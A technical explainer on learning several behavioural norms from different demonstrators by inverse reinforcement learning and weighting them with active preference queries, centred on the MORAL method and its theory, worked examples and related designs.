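# Learning several norms from different demonstrators and weighing them with active preference queries

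## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, either a robot or a program, by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. People also expect the agent to respect norms, which are rules of conduct that nobody wrote into the reward, such as not breaking vases on the way. One approach learns a separate reward from each of several demonstrators, the people or programs whose recorded behaviour shows the norms. A person then compares pairs of behaviours, and the answers determine how much weight each learned reward gets relative to the others and to the designer's reward.

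*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a delivery robot in a small simulated world. The robot's task reward is one point for each parcel it delivers and nothing else. On its way, it passes people who need help, dirty floor tiles, and vases that break if it drives over them. There are two demonstrators, both programs standing in for human experts. One stops to help people, the other cleans the floor, and both steer around the vases. A run lasts only 50 steps, so helping people leaves less time for delivering parcels or cleaning tiles.

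If the robot learns from the task reward alone, it has no reason to avoid a vase that stands on the shortest path. Pooling all the recordings and fitting one reward function to them works for the vases, because the demonstrators agree. For helping and cleaning, where the demonstrators differ, the fitted reward gives some credit to each, in a ratio that depends heavily on how many recordings each demonstrator happened to supply. Nobody chose that ratio, and it is hard to change once both norms are combined in a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a score that reflects the sampling scheme and the fitting procedure, not a neutral "human preference".

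Pooling can also produce behaviour that serves none of the demonstrators well. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, imagine driving data from two experts, one who cares about speed and one who cares about safety. A model that copies the pooled data drives fast in some places and cautiously in others, and achieves neither aim well. They prove that in some environments such a model remains worse on every objective than another available policy, even with unlimited data. Their theorem is about copying actions directly, so it does not apply as it stands to a robot that maximises one fitted reward and therefore pursues a consistent goal. The problem of the accidental ratio still applies to that robot.

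The alternative is to keep the rewards separate, multiply each by a weight and add the products, but somebody has to choose the weights. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the usual procedure semi-blind. An engineer guesses the weights, trains the agent, and adjusts them until the behaviour looks acceptable, but sees only the behaviours that those guesses produced. One of their examples is a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study found an acceptable reward, and a second study, which tried several ways of combining the two aims, found better controllers than the first had reported. Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers end up deciding the tradeoff, which they think should be decided by the people who have to live with the result.

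*Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl 2021) reports an experiment in which only a narrow range of weights balanced two rewards well. In a burning warehouse on a six-by-six grid, an agent earned a task reward for each step it spent at a fire extinguisher, and a second reward, learned from demonstrations, for rescuing six lost workers. The task reward had weight λ and the learned reward had weight 1 − λ. With λ near 0.2, the agent reliably saved everyone and spent the rest of its time at the extinguisher. At 0.15 it spent much less time there, and at 0.25 it no longer saved every worker. Each value of λ required training a new policy. A slightly different set of demonstrations could also change the numerical scale of the learned reward, making the old value of λ useless. This is one toy environment, but the scale problem does not depend on its small size.

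### Reward vectors and the tradeoffs they allow

The formal setting is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. These are standard in reinforcement learning, but here the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s is a vector of several numbers, called reward components. The delivery robot's three components are the task reward, a reward learned from the helper, and a reward learned from the cleaner.

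A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one recorded run, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Since r is a vector, J(π) is also a vector, with one total per component. The returns alone therefore cannot always rank two policies, for example when one delivers more parcels and the other helps more people. A policy dominates another if its return is at least as high on every component and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

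The numbers in this table are invented. For simplicity, each is a count of jobs done, as if every learned reward were exactly one point per person or tile.

| Policy | Parcels | People helped | Tiles cleaned | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 10 | 0 | 0 | Pareto front, convex coverage set |
| Helper | 0 | 10 | 0 | Pareto front, convex coverage set |
| Cleaner | 0 | 0 | 10 | Pareto front, convex coverage set |
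| All-rounder | 4 | 4 | 4 | Pareto front, convex coverage set |
| Errands | 6 | 3 | 0 | Pareto front only |
| Muddle | 3 | 3 | 4 | Dominated by All-rounder |

We can pick one policy by choosing non-negative weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) that sum to 1 and maximising the weighted sum w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃. With equal weights, All-rounder scores 4 and each of the three specialists scores 3.33. If we raise the weight on parcels, w₁, and split the rest equally between the other two components, All-rounder still scores 4 and Courier scores 10w₁, so Courier scores higher once w₁ exceeds 0.4. The robot therefore behaves identically at 0.25 and 0.39, but at 0.41 it stops helping and cleaning altogether. This makes weights hard to guess, because even when the reward is a plain weighted sum, outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights.

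The convex coverage set is the part of the Pareto front containing policies that are best for some choice of weights. Errands is on the front because no policy in the table dominates it, but it is outside the convex coverage set because at least one of the specialists scores higher for any weights. (If the robot may randomise, running Courier on 65% of days and Helper on 35%, it averages 6.5 parcels and 3.5 people, and Errands drops off the front as well.) Hayes and colleagues require a convex coverage set to contain at least one best policy for every choice of weights, while Peschl and colleagues include every such policy. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a practical reason for settling for less than the whole front, which is that the full set can become too large to learn or retrieve.

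### From demonstrations to rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator was acting to maximise some reward and searches for that reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that this is useful because an expert can sometimes show a behaviour more easily than anyone can write it down as a function. They contrast it with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's choice of action without learning a reward. A learned reward is more useful for weighing norms because a designer can add it to parcel points, which can't be done with copied actions.

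*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a simple version. The designer first lists features of the robot's situation, such as people helped, tiles cleaned and vases broken. The reward is a sum of these features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. The algorithm adjusts the coefficients until a policy that maximises the reward produces, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrator.

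*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) stresses that infinitely many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, however many demonstrations there are. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Practical methods add an assumption that rules out such empty answers, but this does not give the reward a meaningful unit. If a reward makes the helper's behaviour optimal, so does twice that reward, so there is no natural exchange rate between "one unit of helping" and one parcel. Demonstrations from the helper alone cannot supply that rate, because the helper was not delivering parcels.

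Two further limits matter for the robot. First, each learned component belongs to a demonstrator and may combine several norms. The helper's reward, for example, covers both helping people and sparing vases, so a weight scales the two together. Second, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from demonstrations of good behaviour may distinguish the best conduct from everything else but still rank mediocre options badly. This is a concern when the final policy is a compromise, which by construction differs from what any single demonstrator did.

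### From answers to weights

A query shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. People answer inconsistently, so the method needs a model of noisy choice, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the idea as a hidden strength for each item, which observed preferences reflect imperfectly. Write R(τ) for the vector of total rewards along a trajectory τ. If a person's weights are w, the probability that the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

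P(τ₁ over τ₂ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · [R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]))

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A weighted difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Close calls are nearly coin flips and clear cases almost never go wrong. The model assumes that mistakes depend on this difference and on nothing else, which is generous to a tired or distracted person. It also assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum in the first place. Someone who wants at least two people helped, and after that cares only for parcels, has no fixed weights to find.

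Bayesian updating turns the answers into a belief about w. Before any query the agent holds a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. After answers q₁ to qₙ it holds the posterior:

p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) × P(q₁ | w) × … × P(qₙ | w)

Each answer thus raises the probability of the weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose there are only two candidates, each with a starting probability of 50%: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which favours parcels, and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which favours people. The person answering the query chooses between a trajectory with three parcels and one person helped and a trajectory with one parcel and three people helped. The probability that they pick the parcel-heavy trajectory is 69% under the first candidate and 31% under the second. If they pick the people-heavy trajectory, the probability of the people-favouring weights rises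 to 69%, and a second answer of the same kind raises it to 83%.

A query wastes the person's time if both candidates predict the same answer. This would happen if the two trajectories differed only in clean tiles, since both candidates give tiles a weight of 0.2. Active query selection means choosing the next comparison based on how informative its answer is expected to be. MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) combines this selection with rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning.

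### Two decisions and two questions

The approach separates what a norm rewards, which it learns from demonstrations, from how much the norm counts, which it learns from preference queries. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They call the reward vector that defines what each value means a "grounding", and the weights that one person or group gives to those values a "value system". They argue that a society can nearly agree on the grounding, as in their example of medicine, while its members differ widely on the weights, as the World Values Survey records.

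If two people disagree about whether carrying a stranger's bag uninvited counts as help, no weight on "helping" will satisfy both. A person's answers to queries also can't introduce a norm that is missing from every reward component, because they only change the weights on components already learned.

When the separation holds, the person has much less to do. The delivery robot's best policy depends only on the ratios between three weights, so the queries have to determine only two numbers, whereas fitting a whole reward function from comparisons would involve thousands. This gives reason to hope that a few queries will be enough. How many the method needs is one of the two questions that decide its practical worth. Peschl and colleagues used 25, spread over eight million steps of simulated practice in the delivery world. Noisy answers, additional components and a poor supply of trajectories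 to compare should all increase the number needed.

The other question is whether the chosen tradeoff still holds when the task changes. With weights of 0.5 on parcels and 0.25 on each of the other components, Courier beats All-rounder in the table by 5 to 4. If the robot moves to a building with longer corridors, where every parcel count falls by 40% and nothing else changes, Courier scores 3 and All-rounder scores 3.2. The same weights now select All-rounder, which also helps people and cleans. Whether this is a fault depends on what the person meant by their answers. If they meant an exchange rate, so many parcels for one person helped, the robot is right to change its behavior. If they wanted a certain mix of work, the weights captured that preference only for the first building.

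## How norms are learned from demonstrations and then weighed by queries

The approach begins with MORAL, which Peschl and colleagues presented in May 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. MORAL combines two earlier methods, which supply most of its parts. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) showed how a neural network can learn a reward from demonstrations without a hand-made list of features. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed how to choose comparisons that quickly narrow down a person's weights.

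### One reward per demonstrator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy imitates one demonstrator. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a single step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)]

Here s′ is the next state, π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a, and f is the output of a neural network. Since π is known, the discriminator's training only has to adjust f. The whole procedure repeats three steps:

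1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f to raise D on the demonstrator's steps and lower it on the policy's steps.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

Substituting the formula for D simplifies the reward in step 3 to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s). The f term rewards actions typical of the demonstrator, and the −log π term rewards actions that the policy seldom takes. The average of −log π over the policy's own choices is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied those choices are. So the policy maximises f plus entropy, which fits a demonstrator who takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one.

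Suppose that when somebody nearby needs a hand, the helper turns towards them 60% of the time and the imitating policy only 20% of the time. If f equals log 0.6 for this step, D is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and the reward is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. The policy therefore learns to turn more often. Once it turns 60% of the time, D is 50% and the reward is 0. Fu and colleagues show that, in general, D is one half everywhere at the optimum and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking each action. It is therefore worth keeping f as the reward, since D is the same for every action.

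There is a choice about how much of f to keep. Fu and colleagues build it from two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is meant to capture the reward itself, and h measures how promising a state is. Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward never changes which policy is best in the training environment. It only gives the agent some of the reward earlier, when it reaches a good position. For use in other environments, Fu and colleagues recommend keeping only g and letting it depend only on the state. Peschl and colleagues keep all of f, which suits their theorem below but ties each component to the environment in which MORAL learned it, a problem when the task changes. Keeping h may also cause a small problem during the queries, because it can make the learned returns of two runs differ when they start from different positions, whatever the robot does afterwards.

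A policy can imitate the demonstrators well even when f is a poor reward. In the burning warehouse, Peschl learned rewards from 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 demonstrations. Even with 10, the imitating policy came close to saving all six workers. But with 10 or 50, the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations, so it classified nearly every new step as the policy's, however closely the step resembled them. With 500, its accuracy on the policy's steps fell to about 50%, as the theory requires. For the delivery world, Peschl used 1,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, and accuracy settled near 60%. This suggests slight overfitting, which Peschl judged acceptable because policies trained on the rewards behaved much like the demonstrators.

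After running this procedure once for each demonstrator, MORAL discards the discriminators. It uses each imitating policy one last time to measure that policy's average return on its own learned reward, and keeps this average for normalisation.

### The loop of training and asking

The second stage starts a new policy from scratch. The reward is now a vector r with the task reward, if there is one, as one entry and the learned rewards f₁ to fₖ as the others. The loop has four steps:

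1. Draw samples from the posterior over weights (at first, the prior) and average them into a single weight vector w̄.
2. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps on the single reward w̄ · r.
3. During that training, repeatedly draw pairs of recent trajectories, score each pair for how much an answer should teach, and keep the best pair so far.
4. Ask the person which trajectory in that pair is better, add the answer to all the earlier ones, and go back to step 1.

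The result is a trained policy and a final estimate of the weights. Training uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time, and it requires a lot of practice. With 25 questions spread evenly over eight million steps in the delivery world, the robot completes about 6,400 runs of 50 steps between questions. Peschl acknowledges that these waits are a burden on the person, who must stay available throughout training.

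MORAL also takes its questions from the practice runs. Sadigh and colleagues compute the trajectories for their questions by optimising over a known model of how the system moves. MORAL has no such model, so it searches among the runs that training has already produced. This takes little extra computation, but the person answering can only compare things that the robot already does. For example, if no recent run helps more than one person, the questions can't show how much the respondent would value helping five.

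Demonstrations must come before queries here because they supply the components to be weighed. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a later thesis, instead uses both demonstrations and comparisons to learn one set of weights. It also puts demonstrations first, recommending active comparisons only after the demonstrations have shaped the belief about those weights.

### The prior and the sampling of the posterior

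Peschl and colleagues use a uniform prior over all weight vectors that have no negative entries and a length of at most 1:

w₁ ≥ 0, …, w_d ≥ 0 and w₁² + … + w_d² ≤ 1

The prior excludes negative weights because every component is supposed to be desirable. With three components, each has an average weight of 0.375 under this prior, so the robot trains on an equal mix before the first question.

These weights do not have to sum to 1. Their ratios determine the tradeoff, and their overall size determines how consistent the predicted answers are. The vectors (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4) describe the same tradeoff. But if one trajectory scores 1 higher on the first component and the same on the second, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person will choose it 55% of the time under the smaller vector and 69% under the larger one. The agent therefore learns from the answers how reliable the person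 is, as well as what they prioritize.

The average of the resulting posterior has no simple formula, so MORAL approximates it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights. From the current weights w, the algorithm proposes a nearby w′. It moves to w′ if the posterior density is higher there. If the density is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the density at w′ divided by the density at w, and otherwise stays at w. Over many steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited weights approximates w̄. The algorithm uses only ratios of densities, so it doesn't need to compute the posterior's normalising constant.

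To help with sampling, Peschl and colleagues replace the logistic function with a similar one, min(1, exp(w · Δ)), where Δ is the return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one. This function reaches its maximum at w = 0 whatever the person has answered, so they start every walk there. Both functions are log-concave, meaning that their logarithms never curve upwards, and with this prior they produce a posterior without separate peaks. If there were two distant peaks, the average w̄ could fall between them, on weights that the answers had made improbable.

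### Choosing a question and using the answer

A good question is one that removes much of the posterior whichever way the person answers. The volume-removal criterion chooses the pair of trajectories τᵢ and τⱼ that achieves

max min( E_w[1 − P(τᵢ over τⱼ | w)], E_w[1 − P(τⱼ over τᵢ | w)] )

where the maximum is over pairs and E_w is an average over the current posterior. If the person prefers τᵢ, Bayesian updating multiplies the density at every w by P(τᵢ over τⱼ | w), which is less than 1. The total shrinks from 1 to the average of that probability, and the remainder is the removed volume. The minimum makes the agent judge each question by its less informative answer. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, describes the same quantity as the difference between the prior and the posterior before normalisation, though it averages over answers instead of taking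 the worse one.

As a small example, suppose two components have weights (w, 1 − w), and w is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. Trajectory A has returns (0.8, 0.2) and trajectory B has returns (0.3, 0.9). Averaged over the three candidates, the model gives B a 52% chance of being preferred. An answer of "B" would then remove 48% of the volume and an answer of "A" 52%, so the question scores 0.48. Comparing B with trajectory C, whose returns are (0.1, 0.1), scores only 0.38 because B is more likely to be preferred under all three candidates. The agent therefore asks the higher-scoring question, about A and B.

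No question can score above 0.5, but a question comparing two identical trajectories reaches that score even though its answer provides no information. Because of this weakness, later researchers chose questions by information gain.

Now suppose the person prefers B. B's weighted lead over A is −0.5w + 0.7(1 − w), or 0.7 − 1.2w. The table shows what follows from that lead, and what would follow if every return were ten times larger.

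| Candidate w | B's lead | Probability of answering B | Posterior | B's lead, returns ×10 | Probability of answering B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 64% | 41% | 5.8 | 99.7% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 52% | 33% | 1.0 | 73% | 42% |
| 0.9 | −0.38 | 41% | 26% | −3.8 | 2% | 1% |

With the original returns, the mean of w, the weight on the first component, falls from 0.50 to about 0.44 because the person chose the trajectory that does better on the second component. A random walk through these candidates would always accept a move from 0.5 to 0.1 and accept a move from 0.5 to 0.9 about 77% of the time.

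With returns ten times larger, the same answer about the same behaviour lowers the mean to about 0.28 and nearly eliminates w = 0.9. The person is no more reliable than before, but the model now treats them as almost incapable of error, so one careless click could rule out the correct weights. Contradictory answers also become misleading. If the person sees the same pair again and chooses A, the original returns leave the three candidates almost as evenly matched as at the start, at 32% to 35% each. The larger returns put 89% on w = 0.5, because only a person who cares about both components would find the choice close.

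*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* points out that the volume removal problem is submodular, which roughly means that a question removes less volume if it is asked later. For such problems, choosing the best question at each step has theoretical guarantees. These don't directly apply to MORAL, because it scores only a sample of pairs from its practice runs, which may not include the best pair.

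### Putting the components on a common scale

Learned rewards have no natural unit, so inflated returns are a danger. In the warehouse, the learned reward's values were larger when Peschl supplied fewer demonstrations. With small datasets, the values also varied widely between training runs on the same demonstrations.

If only one component is inflated, the weights can compensate in principle, because a component with ten times the reward and a tenth of the weight contributes the same amount. But the prior isn't adjusted for the inflation, so an equal mix before the first question would give the inflated component more influence, and suitable weights would lie in a small region of the prior. In the worked example, multiplying only the first component by ten moves the mean of w to 0.18 after a single answer.

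MORAL divides each learned reward by the size of the average return that its own imitating policy πᵢ earned in the first stage:

fᵢ(s, a, s′) ← fᵢ(s, a, s′) / |J(πᵢ)|

One unit is now roughly the amount that a norm's own demonstrator would achieve in a run. The formula takes the absolute value of J(πᵢ) because J(πᵢ) can be negative. At the theoretical optimum, f is the logarithm of a probability and so is never above zero.

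Normalisation also limits how fast the agent can learn. If one trajectory leads by a full unit on one component and ties on the rest, even the largest possible weight, 1, gives it only a 73% chance of being preferred, so a single answer of that kind doesn't move the posterior much. This protects against mistaken answers, but a perfectly consistent person has to answer more questions than they otherwise would. Peschl suggests multiplying the whole reward vector by another constant, which would act as a kind of learning rate for the answers but would also have to be set by the designer.

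The rule applies only to learned rewards, so the designer still needs to choose a sensible scale for the task reward. Peschl tested how much this scale matters in the warehouse by multiplying the task reward by ten. Actively chosen questions worked better than random ones after the change, but their results varied much more from run to run. With only three runs of each kind, this is weak evidence that good questions can make up for poor scaling.

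### What the combined policy minimises

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem for the case in which every component is a learned reward. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log p(τ) − log q(τ)]

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It grows large when p often produces something that is very unlikely under q.

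Let p_π be the distribution of trajectories that a policy π produces, and let pᵢ be the distribution that the learned reward fᵢ implies for demonstrator i:

p_π(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

pᵢ(τ) = (1 / Zᵢ) × μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here μ gives the probability of each starting state, T gives the probability of each next state, and Zᵢ is the constant that makes the probabilities in pᵢ sum to 1. If the first stage reaches its optimum, pᵢ equals the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories.

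**Theorem.** Let the weights wᵢ be non-negative and sum to 1. Then a policy that maximises

E_π[ Σₜ ( Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

also minimises Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ).

**Proof.** Subtract log pᵢ(τ) from log p_π(τ). The terms with μ and T appear in both and cancel, which leaves

KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ) = E_π[ Σₜ ( log π(aₜ | sₜ) − fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ) ] + log Zᵢ

Multiply by wᵢ and add over all the demonstrators. The weights sum to 1, so log π keeps a coefficient of exactly 1:

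Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ) = E_π[ Σₜ ( log π(aₜ | sₜ) − Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ) ] + Σᵢ wᵢ log Zᵢ

The last sum does not depend on π. The expectation is the quantity in the theorem with its sign reversed, so maximising that quantity minimises the weighted sum of divergences. ∎

The policy therefore stays as close as it can to all the demonstrators at once, and the weights determine whose distribution it is most costly to leave. Peschl also gives the solution when the policy can produce any distribution of trajectories, as it can in a deterministic world with a fixed start. It is a weighted geometric mean:

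p*(τ) ∝ p₁(τ)^w₁ × … × pₖ(τ)^wₖ

This is quite different from imitating the helper on some days and the cleaner on others. The following invented example has only four possible runs and gives the two demonstrators equal weights.

| Run | Helper | Cleaner | Alternating between the two | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helps | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Only cleans | 1% | 80% | 40.5% | 24% |
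| Helps and cleans | 18% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| Breaks a vase | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The combined policy favours the run that neither demonstrator finds strange, although neither chooses it often. The last row is less reassuring, because both demonstrators break a vase 1% of the time but the combined policy does so nearly 3% of the time. This happens because multiplying the probabilities shrinks every entry where the demonstrators disagree, and rescaling the results to 100% then raises the entry where they agree.

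The theorem matches MORAL's training only approximately. It gives the entropy term a coefficient of 1, while Peschl and colleagues use 0.25 in their experiments. With the weights held fixed, that is equivalent to keeping the coefficient at 1 and multiplying every reward by four, which concentrates the policy on the runs that were already most likely. In the example, "Helps and cleans" would rise to 89% and broken vases would almost disappear. Normalisation also changes the balance, because dividing f by a large return flattens the distribution that f implies, so unlikely conduct is penalised less. In addition, the weights in the posterior mean w̄ need not sum to 1. The theorem is a good guide to the kind of compromise MORAL is meant to reach, but we can't use it to calculate how the trained robot will behave.

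### What changes when there is a task reward

The task reward has no demonstrator behind it, and hence no distribution for the policy to stay close to. Suppose that the task reward r_T has weight λ and a single learned reward f₁ has weight 1 − λ. Dividing everything by λ leaves the best policy unchanged, and Peschl shows that the objective can then be read as

E_π[ Σₜ r_T(sₜ, aₜ) ] − β KL(p_π ‖ p₁), with β = (1 − λ) / λ

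The robot now maximises its task reward minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's behaviour. With several demonstrators, there is a penalty for each, proportional to that demonstrator's weight. As before, this interpretation is exact only if the entropy term has a matching coefficient. The value that worked well in the warehouse, λ = 0.2, corresponds to β = 4, and the poorer values on either side correspond to β of about 5.7 and 3.

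For any finite β, a large enough gain on the task outweighs the norm against some conduct, unless the demonstrator gave that conduct zero probability. In the deterministic case, the best policy gives each run a probability proportional to p₁(τ) × exp(R_T(τ) / β), where R_T is the run's total task reward. Suppose the helper produces one run that breaks a vase 1% of the time and another run 80% of the time. At β = 1, the robot is equally likely to choose either run if breaking the vase lets it deliver about 4.4 more parcels. At β = 4, that takes about 17.5 more parcels.

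The learned reward also penalizes departures from the helper's usual conduct that have nothing to do with norms. The helper's recordings contain few deliveries, so the reward could discourage the robot from delivering parcels, which is its job. The warehouse experiment is some evidence that this can be avoided, since Peschl's agent learned to do both jobs there even though the demonstrator had neglected the fire extinguisher entirely. MORAL relies on the person's answers to find the narrow range of weights where this works.

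### Two earlier designs

Others had already tried adding learned norms to a hand-written task reward. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. They pool records of human conduct into one policy and compare the agent's policy with it during training. If the agent favours an action that people almost never take, it receives a penalty of c_n times the divergence between the two policies. If it neglects an action that people nearly always take, it receives a bonus of c_p times the divergence. Otherwise, it receives only the task reward.

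In one of Wu and Lin's tests, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying, and the robot is rewarded only for reaching the milk quickly. With ethics shaping, it learned to walk around the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated humans did. The designer chooses c_n, c_p and the two thresholds that define "almost never" and "nearly always". Wu and Lin report the best results over several settings of c_n and c_p, so the balance comes from tuning. They also deliberately limit the method to conduct on which people agree. If one group helps and another cleans, neither action is nearly universal in the pooled policy, and the bonus may never apply.

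Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, combine whole policies instead of rewards. Their example is Pac-Man with an unwritten norm against eating ghosts, even though eating them earns points. One policy maximises the score. Another maximises a reward learned from 100 demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. At every move, an orchestrator picks which policy acts. It learns how to choose from a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight λ on the learned reward and 1 − λ on the score. The sum includes each policy's estimate of future rewards.

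At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator sensibly followed the norm-abiding policy while ghosts were edible and the score-maximising policy at all other times, when the norm could not be broken. But the agent's behaviour was very sensitive to λ. It ate many ghosts up to λ = 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The user sets λ by hand, and Noothigattu and colleagues leave learning it to future work.

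| Design | Learned from demonstrations | Combined with the task through | Who sets the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping (Wu and Lin) | One pooled human policy | Bonuses and penalties added to the task reward | The designer, by tuning scales and thresholds |
| Policy orchestration (Noothigattu and colleagues) | One reward, then a policy trained on it | A choice between two finished policies at each move | The user, by setting λ |
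| MORAL (Peschl and colleagues) | One reward per demonstrator | A weighted sum of rewards, then one new policy | A person, by comparing trajectories |

A strict ranking of values would remove the need to balance them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes such a design, in which a lower-ranked reward matters only between options that tie on everything above it. This suits norms that nobody wants to trade off against others. It would work badly for the delivery robot, because if helping ranked above cleaning, cleaning would count only when the robot's options tied exactly on helping, and vice versa.

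MORAL's choices are harder to interpret than those made with orchestration. An observer of the Pac-Man agent can see at every move whether it is pursuing the score or following the norm, whereas MORAL combines everything in a single neural network, which Peschl concedes offers no direct explanation of its choices. But MORAL's robot can make moves that neither of two specialists would have made. For example, it can learn a delivery route that passes a person in need, even if a robot that only made deliveries or only helped people would never take that route.

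## Proofs about combining demonstrators who disagree

MORAL learns a separate reward from each demonstrator and then combines them. It could instead pool all the recordings, or share only the parts on which the demonstrators agree. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compare these three options mathematically for behaviour cloning, which learns no reward, so extending their theorems to learned rewards is an inference.

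### Why pooling can fail

Their proof that pooling can fail uses an environment with a single state, in which the agent chooses among three actions at every step.

| Action | First reward | Second reward | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | Demonstrator A, always |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | Demonstrator B, always |
| a₃ | 5/6 | 5/6 | Nobody |

Both demonstrators are on the Pareto front, since only a₁ earns a full point on the first reward and only a₂ on the second. If each supplies half of the recordings, a policy fitted to the pool takes a₁ half the time and a₂ the other half. It earns 0.5 per step on both rewards, while always taking a₃ would earn 0.83 on both. Over a whole run the loss is 1 / (3(1 − γ)) on each reward, or about 33 points when γ is 0.99. More data can't help, because the policy already matches the recorded frequencies exactly.

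No recording contains a₃, so copying the demonstrators separately would not find it either. Separate copying does at least produce two policies on the front.

Pooling causes further problems when there are many states. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test world, a submarine trades off a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues pooled recordings from one demonstrator who minimised time and another who maximised treasure. The fitted policy chose at random in every state where the two disagreed. The closest policy on the front chose at random in only one state, between two adjacent treasures.

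An earlier theorem suggests that fitting a single reward to pooled data can fail in a similar way. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) apply inverse reinforcement learning to a mixture of runs from two agents that maximise different rewards, modelling the reward as a weighted sum of features. If an agent follows the learned reward with the degree of randomness that the learning method assumes, its average feature totals lie on the straight line between those of the two original agents.

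In the example above, with the two rewards as features, the theorem requires each feature to average 0.5 per step. The learned policy must therefore avoid a₃, which would raise both averages. The fitting procedure can achieve this only by giving both features negative coefficients, so the learned reward penalises what A and B were pursuing. If the designer allows only non-negative coefficients, the best fit is zero for both.

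### Sharing only the undisputed states

Copying each demonstrator separately takes a lot of data, because the agent has to guess what to do in any state that the recordings miss. To keep the loss in return below ε, behaviour cloning needs on the order of |X| / ((1 − γ)²ε) recorded steps, where |X| is the number of states. The number of steps needed from each demonstrator therefore grows with the number of states, even if the demonstrators behave identically in almost all of them.

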